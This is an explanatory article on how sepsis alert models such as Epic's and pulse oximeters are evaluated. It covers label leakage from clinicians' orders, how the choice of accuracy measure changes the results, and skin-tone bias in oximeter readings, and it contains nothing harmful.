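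The choice of label also affects how good an alert looks. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals and counted any patient with a sepsis diagnosis code as a case, which put sepsis at 18% of hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.73, and at a threshold of 5 the sensitivity was 66% and the PPV 44%. Those figures imply a specificity of about 81%, close to Michigan's 83%. If only 7% of the Colorado patients had counted as septic, as in Michigan, the PPV would have been about 21% with the same sensitivity and specificity. Most of the difference between Colorado's PPV of 44% and Michigan's 12% therefore reflects how common sepsis was in each dataset, which depends on both the definition and the patients.

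### How an antibiotic order raises measured accuracy

Epic's model used medication orders, including those for antibiotics, as inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so these orders can reflect their suspicion. Kamran and colleagues call this "label leakage".

An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model's only input is whether doctors have ordered antibiotics. By the time sepsis begins, doctors have ordered them for 50 of those 70 patients. They have also ordered them for 93 of the other 930 patients, to treat other infections.

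| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics ordered | 50 | 93 | 143 | 35% |
| No order | 20 | 837 | 857 | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 6%, every patient with an order triggers an alert and nobody else does. Sensitivity is 71%, specificity 90% and PPV 35%. The AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.81. That is within the range Epic reported for its real model, even though this one has no information about the patient's body.

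The alerts are also useless as warnings. All 50 correct alerts fire because a doctor has just ordered the treatment that the alert is supposed to prompt. An hour earlier, before any orders, every patient would have had the same score and the AUROC would have been 0.5. The 20 untreated septic patients get a predicted risk of 2.3%, which is lower than the 7% rate of sepsis among all patients.

Adding vital signs improves such a model but does not remove the problem. In a logistic regression, an antibiotic order multiplies the odds of sepsis by a fixed factor, 22.5 in the example. If that factor stayed the same, a patient's predicted risk would rise from 3% based on vital signs alone to 41% when the doctor ordered antibiotics. The penalty on large weights would not remove the antibiotic order from the model, because the order predicts the label.

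The real data fit this account. Kamran and colleagues studied a larger set of Michigan hospitalizations, from October 2018 to December 2020. In 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered tests or treatments suggestive of sepsis before the patient met the criteria. When the team excluded scores from after the first such order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. They attribute the drop partly to the model's use of clinicians' orders and partly to the smaller amount of data early in a hospital stay. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for the first lactate test. Some of that delay may have occurred because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

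Antibiotics are the most obvious source of leakage, but not the only one. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, studied emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half of whom had sepsis. In their training data, 99% of septic patients had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others. Knowing only whether a patient had been tested would give an AUROC of about 0.75. The definition of sepsis and the selection of patients may have exaggerated the difference, but the example shows that removing drug orders from a model would not be enough to prevent leakage.

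Prasad and colleagues warn of an "awareness deadlock". A doctor who does not suspect sepsis does not order the tests for it, and a model may treat the missing results as a sign of low risk. The low score reassures the doctor, who then waits longer to order the tests, so an alert system could be worse than none.

They also showed that a model can do without such inputs. One that used only age, sex and measurements available for nearly every patient on arrival had an AUROC of 0.77 in held-out data. Adding a simple indicator of serious existing illness and three yes-or-no questions for staff raised the AUROC to 0.83, though answering the questions is a little extra work for the nurse.

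### Use at other hospitals

Epic trained the model on data from three health systems. Michigan was not one of them, and the data were several years old by the time of the test. The journal's editorial argued that a model that works in one setting or period may not work in another. A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, looked for reasons the model's performance might vary between hospitals.

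Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas in 2023. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes. They suggest that the model performed poorly partly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic and Black, differed racially from those in Epic's data. The evidence for this is thin, since sepsis rates did not differ significantly by race and they did not compare the alert's accuracy between racial groups. Emergency patients also differ from ward patients in many other ways.

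The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's can arise without a change of hospital. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, including scores from after sepsis had begun, the AUROC at Michigan was 0.87, higher than anything in Epic's range. The hospital and the formula were the same as for Michigan's lower figures. Differences between patients may still have reduced accuracy, but nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain.

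### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold and ignored the tuning that should precede real use. The company told Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

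A higher threshold would have raised the PPV. Epic reported a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, according to Aquino in the pathology magazine *CAP Today*. But Michigan's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, already missed 67% of cases, and a higher one would have missed more. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Higher thresholds also delay the alert. In a 2023 study described by EHRIntelligence, an industry news site, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

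Epic's best point was that the model was meant to identify patients who are harder to recognize, and that in real-time use it would probably have caught the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, as the company told TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*). A hospital with enough staff might find it reasonable to handle 38 alerts for each of them. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

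Singh conceded that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and urged people on Twitter not to mock the company. The two sides differed over the definition of sepsis and the timing of its onset. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model have since produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. These values can all be correct because each can measure something different.

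Even if Epic calculated its accuracy figures correctly, the definitions of sepsis are not equally suited to the model's stated purpose. An alert for a patient with sepsis whom clinicians never recognize is a success, but a label based on billing codes counts it as a false alarm. Epic's figures therefore could not show how well the model did the job the company had described.

### How it spread before independent testing

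Epic released the model in 2017, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. By the time of the Michigan study, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it. It was part of the medical records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems already had, so a hospital could switch it on without buying or connecting another product. Demand was strong because federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis.

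Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The incentive program began in 2017 and covered Epic's algorithms in general.

Regulators did little to slow the model's spread, which the Michigan team blamed on "loose federal regulations" and ease of integration. MedCity News reported that hospitals often adopt such algorithms with little outside review. This left customers to check the model themselves, and although they had the formula and their own patients' records, they often lacked the staff to run a validation. Michigan tested the model after Singh took charge of a university committee on uses of machine learning and found that no one had independently checked the vendor's claims.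 *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's second version, reports that health systems still commonly introduce sepsis tools without internal validation.

### What stored records can establish

Retrospective external validation is cheap and puts no patient at risk. It can show a hospital how well a model ranks the hospital's patients by risk, how many alerts staff would receive and how often those alerts would come before treatment. At Michigan, it showed that the model was less accurate than advertised when the test used clinical criteria for sepsis and only scores from before sepsis began.

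The validation study could not show what clinicians would have done with the alerts, because stored records contain only the treatment each patient received. Some of the 183 patients might have received antibiotics hours sooner, or a nurse tired of false alarms might have dismissed the warning. Some patients with timely antibiotics might also have received them earlier, since "timely" allowed up to three hours after onset.

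Records from a hospital already using the alert are even harder to interpret. In the Texas study, alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis and could also have affected later scores.

The Michigan and Texas studies did not measure whether the alert saved lives, and a model with a low AUROC might still help if its alerts bring a nurse to a few neglected patients. Testing this requires comparing patients treated with and without the alert. Researchers at MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, ran such a randomized trial in their emergency department and reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner.

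## How the accuracy measure changes the verdict on sepsis alerts

A hospital that cannot run a trial has to judge a sepsis alert by accuracy figures. Whoever calculates them must decide which of a patient's many scores to use, how soon sepsis must follow an alert for it to count as correct, and which patients without sepsis to include. These decisions are part of the model's specification, because developers use the figures to choose between candidate models and hospitals use them to set alert thresholds.

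### Three cut-offs for the first model

Kamran and colleagues calculated the first model's AUROCs from 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Each AUROC uses every patient's highest score up to a different cut-off time. The table also gives the sensitivity and PPV at Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
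| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the last row covers warnings given before clinicians have visibly begun to act. Its PPV is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff would have found about as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

The AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before the first blood culture were counted, and 0.61 when the cut-off was the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Only 29% of septic patients had an order for fluids, typically at about the time they met the sepsis criteria, so the fluids cut-off excluded few scores.

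Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the effect of having less data from the effect of leakage, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when the cut-off moved from the sepsis criteria to the first treatment order, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests, roughly, that more than half of Epic's loss would have happened without any leakage.

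The cut-off also changes which model a developer would have preferred. Epic's model did better when all scores before patients met the sepsis criteria were counted, while the simple model did better when only scores before the first treatment order were counted, though neither was useful by that second measure.

### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by a billing code. Hospitals can also tune the model by refitting it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

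The new label is closer to the patient's physical state because it requires organ dysfunction. But it also requires a suspected infection, which is usually identified in hospital records by orders for a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whose infection no doctor suspects is therefore still counted as not having sepsis, as under the old label.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. For each system, the team found the threshold that caught 60% of septic patients before onset. In the table, "per patient" means one result for each hospital visit, and "per prediction" means every 15-minute score counts separately.

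| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Same, before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

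A hospital cannot copy another's threshold, because the same threshold can work differently at different hospitals. Epic suggested starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, that would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients. At Emory, it would have caught more than 60% but would also have produced extra false alarms.

Version 2 beat the original, which the hospitals kept running in the background, at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The comparison favored version 2, because the hospitals had tuned it and the test used the definition it was trained on. But the matching definition cannot fully explain its better results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits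 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the federal definition for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition.

Version 2's most important improvement is that its ranking of patients does not depend on orders for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, whereas the first model's largely did. When the four-system team counted only scores from before the first such order, version 2's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

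Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test too, with less decisive results. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so this cut-off excluded few additional scores. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. A measure of precision across thresholds also rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients still in the comparison. If those were mainly people sick enough to need a lactate test, they would have been harder to rank even without leakage. In the four-system study, the lactate cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

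The team excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a complete blood count result from the four systems' figures, because Epic advises against relying on version 2 in that hour unless the result is available. These patients made up 10% of septic cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Michigan's 60% sensitivity applies to the other 70% of septic cases, so the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all septic patients there.

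### Two patients, hour by hour

Per-patient scoring reduces a hospital stay to one number, usually the highest score. Suppose a model scores two patients once an hour. Patient A arrives in pain with a fast heartbeat, settles, and then develops sepsis at hour 10. Patient B never develops sepsis and goes home after hour 6.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
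| Patient A | 35 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 40 |
| Patient B | 24 | 22 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 8 | | | |

The model's accuracy is perfect when measured per patient. Patient A, who has sepsis, has a highest score of 40, and patient B, who doesn't, has a highest score of 24, so the AUROC is 1. The alert threshold is 25, so only A triggers an alert, and sensitivity and PPV are both 100%.

If each prediction is counted separately, a score is a case when sepsis begins within the next four hours. A's scores from hours 6 to 9 are cases, and the other 11 are not. The case has the higher score in 24 of the 44 possible pairs of a case and a non-case, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. The model raises alerts at hours 1, 2, 3 and 9, and only the last is correct, so the PPV is 25%. Per-patient scoring did not count the three false alarms as errors because A eventually became septic. It also did not count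 the low scores at hours 6 to 8 as errors, although a warning then would have given staff more time.

Muting alerts makes matters worse. If the first alert mutes others for the next eight hours, staff see only the alert at hour 1, which comes nine hours before sepsis begins and counts as false. They never see the alert at hour 9, the only correct one.

Per-patient scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose B stays another 60 hours and scores 45 once, after a procedure, while the other 59 new scores are below 14. The per-patient AUROC falls from 1 to 0 because B's highest score now exceeds A's. The per-prediction AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.92 because the 59 low scores rank below A's. Longer stays by patients without sepsis therefore tend to lower the per-patient AUROC and raise the per-prediction AUROC.

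### The Tufts results

The real version 2 behaves much like the model in the example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system. The model ran silently and without local tuning. The team used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one.

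The team then went through the stays hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

Length of stay explains part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.62. Patients without sepsis typically left after 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a different result for intensive care, based on a research model and 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Using each patient's highest score gave about the same AUROC as counting every prediction (0.67). Shortening the records of patients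 without sepsis to match the time others took to become septic raised the highest-score AUROC by 0.08.

The first model may have been at the same disadvantage at Michigan. In Kamran's data, septic patients met the sepsis criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. Because the latter never met the criteria, their highest scores were presumably taken from their whole stay. The 0.62 in the middle row of Kamran's table could therefore understate how well the model separated septic from non-septic patients who had been in hospital equally long.

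### Comparing Tufts with the tuned hospitals

The per-prediction AUROC was 0.62 at Tufts and 0.75 to 0.86 in the four-system study. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon, the same horizon used at Tufts. Local tuning may well help, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the untuned model's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls within the 0.82 to 0.92 range of the four tuned systems. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

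The Tufts team used a stricter method. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the model had to rank patients who had been in hospital equally long. The other two studies appear to have pooled all their predictions, which also gives a model credit for higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely to begin. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours. The Tufts team also started at hour two, which excluded the period when the model raised alerts most often.

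The studies also defined sepsis differently. All three used versions of Sepsis-3, but Tufts measured organ dysfunction with a short bedside score, while the four-system team used the full score, which relies on laboratory results. Their prediction horizons were 4 and 12 hours, compared with 8 at Tufts. For all these reasons, the 0.62 does not show how much accuracy is lost by leaving the model untuned.

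The PPVs are much closer together than the AUROCs. Calculated per prediction, PPV was 4% at Tufts and between 2% and 5% in the four systems for sepsis within 4 or 12 hours. Despite the differences in AUROC, a nurse responding to each alert as it came would have found that at least 19 in 20 were not followed by sepsis within the period tested.

The usual response to so many alerts is to mute the system for a set time after each one. In Berlin, a threshold that caught 80% of the hours leading up to sepsis would have produced 0.55 alarms an hour for a patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Muting for four hours after each alarm reduced that to about three a day. In the four-system study, muting also greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

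The Tufts result shows that muting the model after a false alarm can hide a later, correct alert, since false alarms early in a stay are common among patients who later develop sepsis. The simulation probably overstates this problem, because it muted the model after every alert, whereas hospitals often do so only when a clinician has judged the alert to be false. A nurse who saw the first alert may also watch the patient more closely, so a hidden second alert does not always mean a missed case.

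### Easy and hard comparisons

An AUROC also depends on who counts as a non-case. At Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of the visits, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for admitted patients would have flagged 36% of them, with a PPV of 19.5%.

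Age had a similar effect at Tufts. The per-patient AUROC was 0.86 for all adults but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Part of the AUROC for all adults comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, which staff can do without a model.

A higher AUROC does not necessarily mean more useful alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the federal quality definition of sepsis gave the highest AUROC, 0.94, but a PPV of only 7% at the balanced threshold, compared with 11% for Sepsis-3. The PPV was lower because only 1.2% of visits met the federal definition, while 2.9% met Sepsis-3.

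### Matching the measure to the decision

A team that keeps a watchlist of patients to review once a day needs the per-patient PPV. At the four systems it was 13% to 26%, so the team would review four to eight patients for each one who developed sepsis. That could be a reasonable use of time if each review is a quick look at the chart. The team should also check that patients without sepsis stayed long enough for the model to have a chance to flag them.

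A nurse who has just received an alert needs a different figure, the chance that this patient will become septic soon enough for action now to matter. This is the per-prediction PPV, calculated for the hours in which the nurse could act and with the hospital's muting rule in force. A 4% chance may justify another set of vital signs but is a weak reason to start antibiotics. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which version 2's PPV exceeded 50%, and its net benefit was positive only where users considered false alarms a minor burden.

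Using only scores from before the first clinical order tests whether the model adds to what doctors already know. Version 2 does much better on this test than the first model did, although neither version's results show whether its alerts save lives. Researchers can study how far ahead sepsis is detectable by taking every septic patient's score at exactly six hours before onset, but clinicians can't use a model that way because they don't know the time of onset in advance.

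An alert that correctly precedes sepsis onset can still come late. At the four systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met Sepsis-3, and at Tufts a median of two hours before. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, a typical correct alert at Tufts came about five hours too late. But clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than when working on a busy ward, where an alert two hours before onset could still precede the first antibiotic order. At the four systems, correct alerts often did precede that order, coming a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign of clinical suspicion.

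## Paired measurements of pulse oximeters and skin tone

Pulse oximeters are easier to test than sepsis alerts, because researchers disagree about when a patient's sepsis began but can measure oxygen saturation directly in arterial blood. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures how much of the hemoglobin carries oxygen in a sample drawn at the same moment as the oximeter reading, and the difference between the two values is the oximeter's error. Hospital records contain many thousands of these pairs. In most studies of them, oximeters read higher in patients with darker skin than in patients with lighter skin at the same arterial saturation.

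### From two beams of light to a percentage

A fingertip oximeter sends red light at 660 nm and infrared light at 940 nm through the finger and measures how much of each gets through. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light and less infrared than hemoglobin with oxygen. Skin, bone and venous blood also absorb light, but in nearly constant amounts. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger and briefly reduces the light that gets through, so this dip gives information about arterial blood in particular.

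For each color, the device divides the dip, ΔT, by the average light transmitted, T. It then takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared).

The less oxygen the blood carries, the more red light each pulse absorbs and the larger R becomes. The device converts R into a reading, known as SpO2, with two constants:

SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R.

Manufacturers find the constants by fitting a calibration curve to measurements from healthy volunteers, who breathe gas mixtures with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and draw arterial blood. With C1 = 110 and C2 = 25, round numbers chosen for illustration, an R of 0.72 gives a reading of 92%. In the terms used for other prediction models, R is the input, arterial saturation is the label, and the volunteers supply the training data.

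### How melanin biases the reading

Dividing by the average is meant to cancel the effect of skin color. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocks half the light, it halves both the dip and the average, and R stays the same. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, explain that this works only for light of a single wavelength. Oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose light typically spreads over more than 20 nm. Melanin absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that passes through dark skin is shifted toward longer wavelengths, where hemoglobin with and without oxygen differ less in how much light they absorb. This makes R smaller and the reading higher.

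Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths. A pulse dims the shorter one by 1.20%, the longer one by 0.96% and the infrared beam by 1.50%. If the skin lets both red wavelengths through equally, the pulse dims the red light by 1.08% overall, R is 0.72 and the reading is 92%. If melanin lets through twice as much of the longer wavelength as of the shorter, the pulse dims the red light by 1.04%, R is 0.69 and the reading is about 92.7%, although the blood is the same.

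Calibration could correct for this shift if everyone had the same skin tone. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the people in a typical calibration sample have light skin, so the constants suit light skin and readings for darker skin come out too high. A sample of mostly dark-skinned volunteers would instead make readings for light-skinned patients too low. A more even mix would only distribute the error differently, because the device does not measure how much melanin the light passed through. This is a form of distribution shift, in which the relation between R and arterial saturation differs between the volunteers and the patients.

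Benner and colleagues recommend single-wavelength light sources such as laser diodes. They predict that these would cut occult hypoxemia (low arterial oxygen that an oximeter reports as acceptable) by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. The projection is rough because they drew a straight line through the two groups' average errors and extended it to zero melanin, which assumes that melanin explains the whole difference. In a simulation described in the review *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, the width of the light's spectrum also affected the bias. Lasers would also have to avoid overheating the skin.

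### Hospital records compared by race

Anesthetists and physiologists had reported the bias for decades, but it became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic through a short study by Sjoding and colleagues (2020). They compared pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. Of these pairs, 10,789 came from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital between January and July 2020. The other 37,308 came from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

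Some patients had arterial saturations below 88% when their pulse oximeters read between 92% and 96%, a range that would reassure most clinicians. At Michigan this happened in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In the intensive care group the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The oximeters at Michigan were also worse at distinguishing arterial saturations below 88% from higher ones in Black patients (AUROC 0.84) than in White patients (0.89).

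Later studies mostly found a difference in the same direction. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies with 732,505 paired measurements from 207,464 hospital patients. Occult hypoxemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients when the studies counted patients, and 2.31 times as common when they counted measurement pairs.

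These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that are wrong. Like a PPV, they depend on how common the condition is as well as on the device. If Black patients in the records had low oxygen more often, some gap would appear even if the oximeter were equally accurate for both groups. Data from US veterans' hospitals help to rule this out as the whole explanation. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same median arterial saturation in Black and White patients (94.3% and 94.0%), but a median oximeter reading of 97% in Black patients and 95% in White patients.

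The racial gap in the veterans' data does not appear to come from delays between the two measurements. A patient's saturation can change in ten minutes, so some apparent oximeter errors may be real changes. Valbuena and colleagues studied 30,039 pairs of measurements from patients outside intensive care. When the oximeter read 92% or more, arterial saturation was below 88% in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from White patients. If delays had caused this gap, it should have shrunk when the measurements were closer together. After adjustment for age, sex and illness, the gap was 4.0 percentage points for pairs up to ten minutes apart, 3.7 for those up to five minutes apart and 4.6 for those up to two minutes apart.

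The rates are suspiciously high for both groups. The team could not confirm that a co-oximeter had measured the arterial samples, and some may have come from veins by mistake. The team also estimated that oximeters had missed an extra 573,000 episodes of low oxygen in Black veterans over seven years, assuming that occult hypoxemia is as common when doctors don't draw arterial blood as when they do. Doctors usually draw it when they are worried about a patient, so the true number is probably much lower.

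The veterans' data give little support for measuring a patient's oximeter error once and subtracting it from later readings. Among White patients whose first pair of the day agreed closely, a later reading of 92% coincided with an actual saturation below 88% about 2.7% of the time. The estimate for Black patients was 12.9%, though with a confidence interval from below zero to 29%. Parr and colleagues also found signs that accuracy varies a good deal within the same patient.

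Two other objections are harder to answer from old records. Hospitals record race, not skin tone, and people of the same race can have very different skin. This probably makes the effect of very dark skin look smaller than it is, but race can also be associated with other things that affect oximeter readings, such as poor circulation. The records also mix oximeters from different makers. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding's team and nearly all the recent reports drew conclusions about oximetry in general from such pooled data. It also cites a study of COVID-19 patients in which the order of the errors is hard to explain by skin tone alone. When arterial saturation was 85% to 89%, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients.

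### The English study with measured skin tone

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports EXAKT, a study commissioned after England's National Health Service (NHS) raised concerns about oximeters. The study addressed race, timing and product together. The team tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the NHS had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. The participants were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. They already had a catheter in an artery, so staff could draw blood without another needle.

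Staff placed two of the five models on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately drew the blood. The 5,656 blood measurements yielded 11,018 pairs. To measure skin tone, staff pressed a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light, to the back of the hand four times. From the lightness L* and yellowness b* of the skin, the team calculated an angle,

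ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*),

which is higher for lighter skin. The recruiters deliberately included many people with darker skin. The main comparison is between an ITA of −44°, the median among patients with dark skin, and 46°, the median among those with light or very light skin.

At the same arterial saturation, all five oximeter models gave higher readings in darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often the reading was above 94% when arterial saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases in lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% in darker skin. Within each model, these misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as frequent in darker skin.

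The study does not cover the larger oximeters that hospitals connect to bedside monitors. Its participants were also not much like the people who used these devices at home, since severe illness can reduce blood flow to the fingers, and earlier work found that poor blood flow makes the skin-tone bias worse. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood measurements showed saturations below 88%, so the estimates of occult hypoxemia are imprecise. The evidence on hospital devices is thinner. Martin and colleagues cite a 12-patient study of a critical care oximeter that found considerable overestimation in darker skin. They also cite two larger studies that judged skin tone by eye or by other subjective methods. One, with 394 patients, found more bias in darker skin, while the other, with 400, found no effect.

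### How a small bias becomes a large gap

A bias of about one point matters because clinicians compare the reading with a limit. Among patients whose true saturation is 92%, the average reading is 92.5% in lighter skin and 93.7% in darker skin. If readings are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an alarm limit of 94% is one standard deviation above the average for lighter skin but only 0.2 above the average for darker skin. As a result, 16% of readings in lighter skin and 42% in darker skin are too high to trigger the alarm, so the low oxygen is missed.

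The table repeats the calculation for other limits. It also shows the false alarms among patients whose true saturation is a healthy 96%, assuming the device makes the same errors at that level.

| Alarm limit | Missed, lighter skin | Missed, darker skin | False alarms, lighter skin | False alarms, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 63% | 87% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 94% | 16% | 42% | 5% | 0.7% |
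| 96% | 1% | 6% | 37% | 13% |

The bias is 1.2 points in every row, yet the ratio of misses rises from about 1.4 to more than 6 as the limit moves up. A device that reads low for everyone has the same effect as a higher limit. Such a device misses few cases in either group, but a large share of the misses are in patients with darker skin. This helps explain the wide range of ratios in EXAKT. The oximeter with the most misses, 26.9% in lighter skin and 62.2% in darker skin, had the lowest ratio, 2.3.

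Regulators' usual pass mark hardly registers any of this. It is called A_RMS, for accuracy root mean square, and combines the average error with the spread:

A_RMS = √(average error² + standard deviation²).

The invented device has an average error of 0.5 points in lighter skin and 1.7 in darker skin, which gives A_RMS values of 1.6 and 2.3. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the A_RMS limit at 3% for sensors that clip to a finger. In a test group with 15% dark-skinned volunteers, the overall A_RMS would be 1.7, so the device would pass while missing 42% of low saturations in darker skin and 16% in lighter skin. Averages can hide a failing subgroup in any prediction model, but this device would pass even if A_RMS were calculated separately for darker skin.

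EXAKT found the same thing in real devices. A_RMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones because random scatter dominated it. At high saturations the oximeters read too low for everyone, so the upward shift in readings for darker skin could reduce the error. Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard for oximeters relies on A_RMS alone, requires data from only ten people and sets no skin tone requirements.

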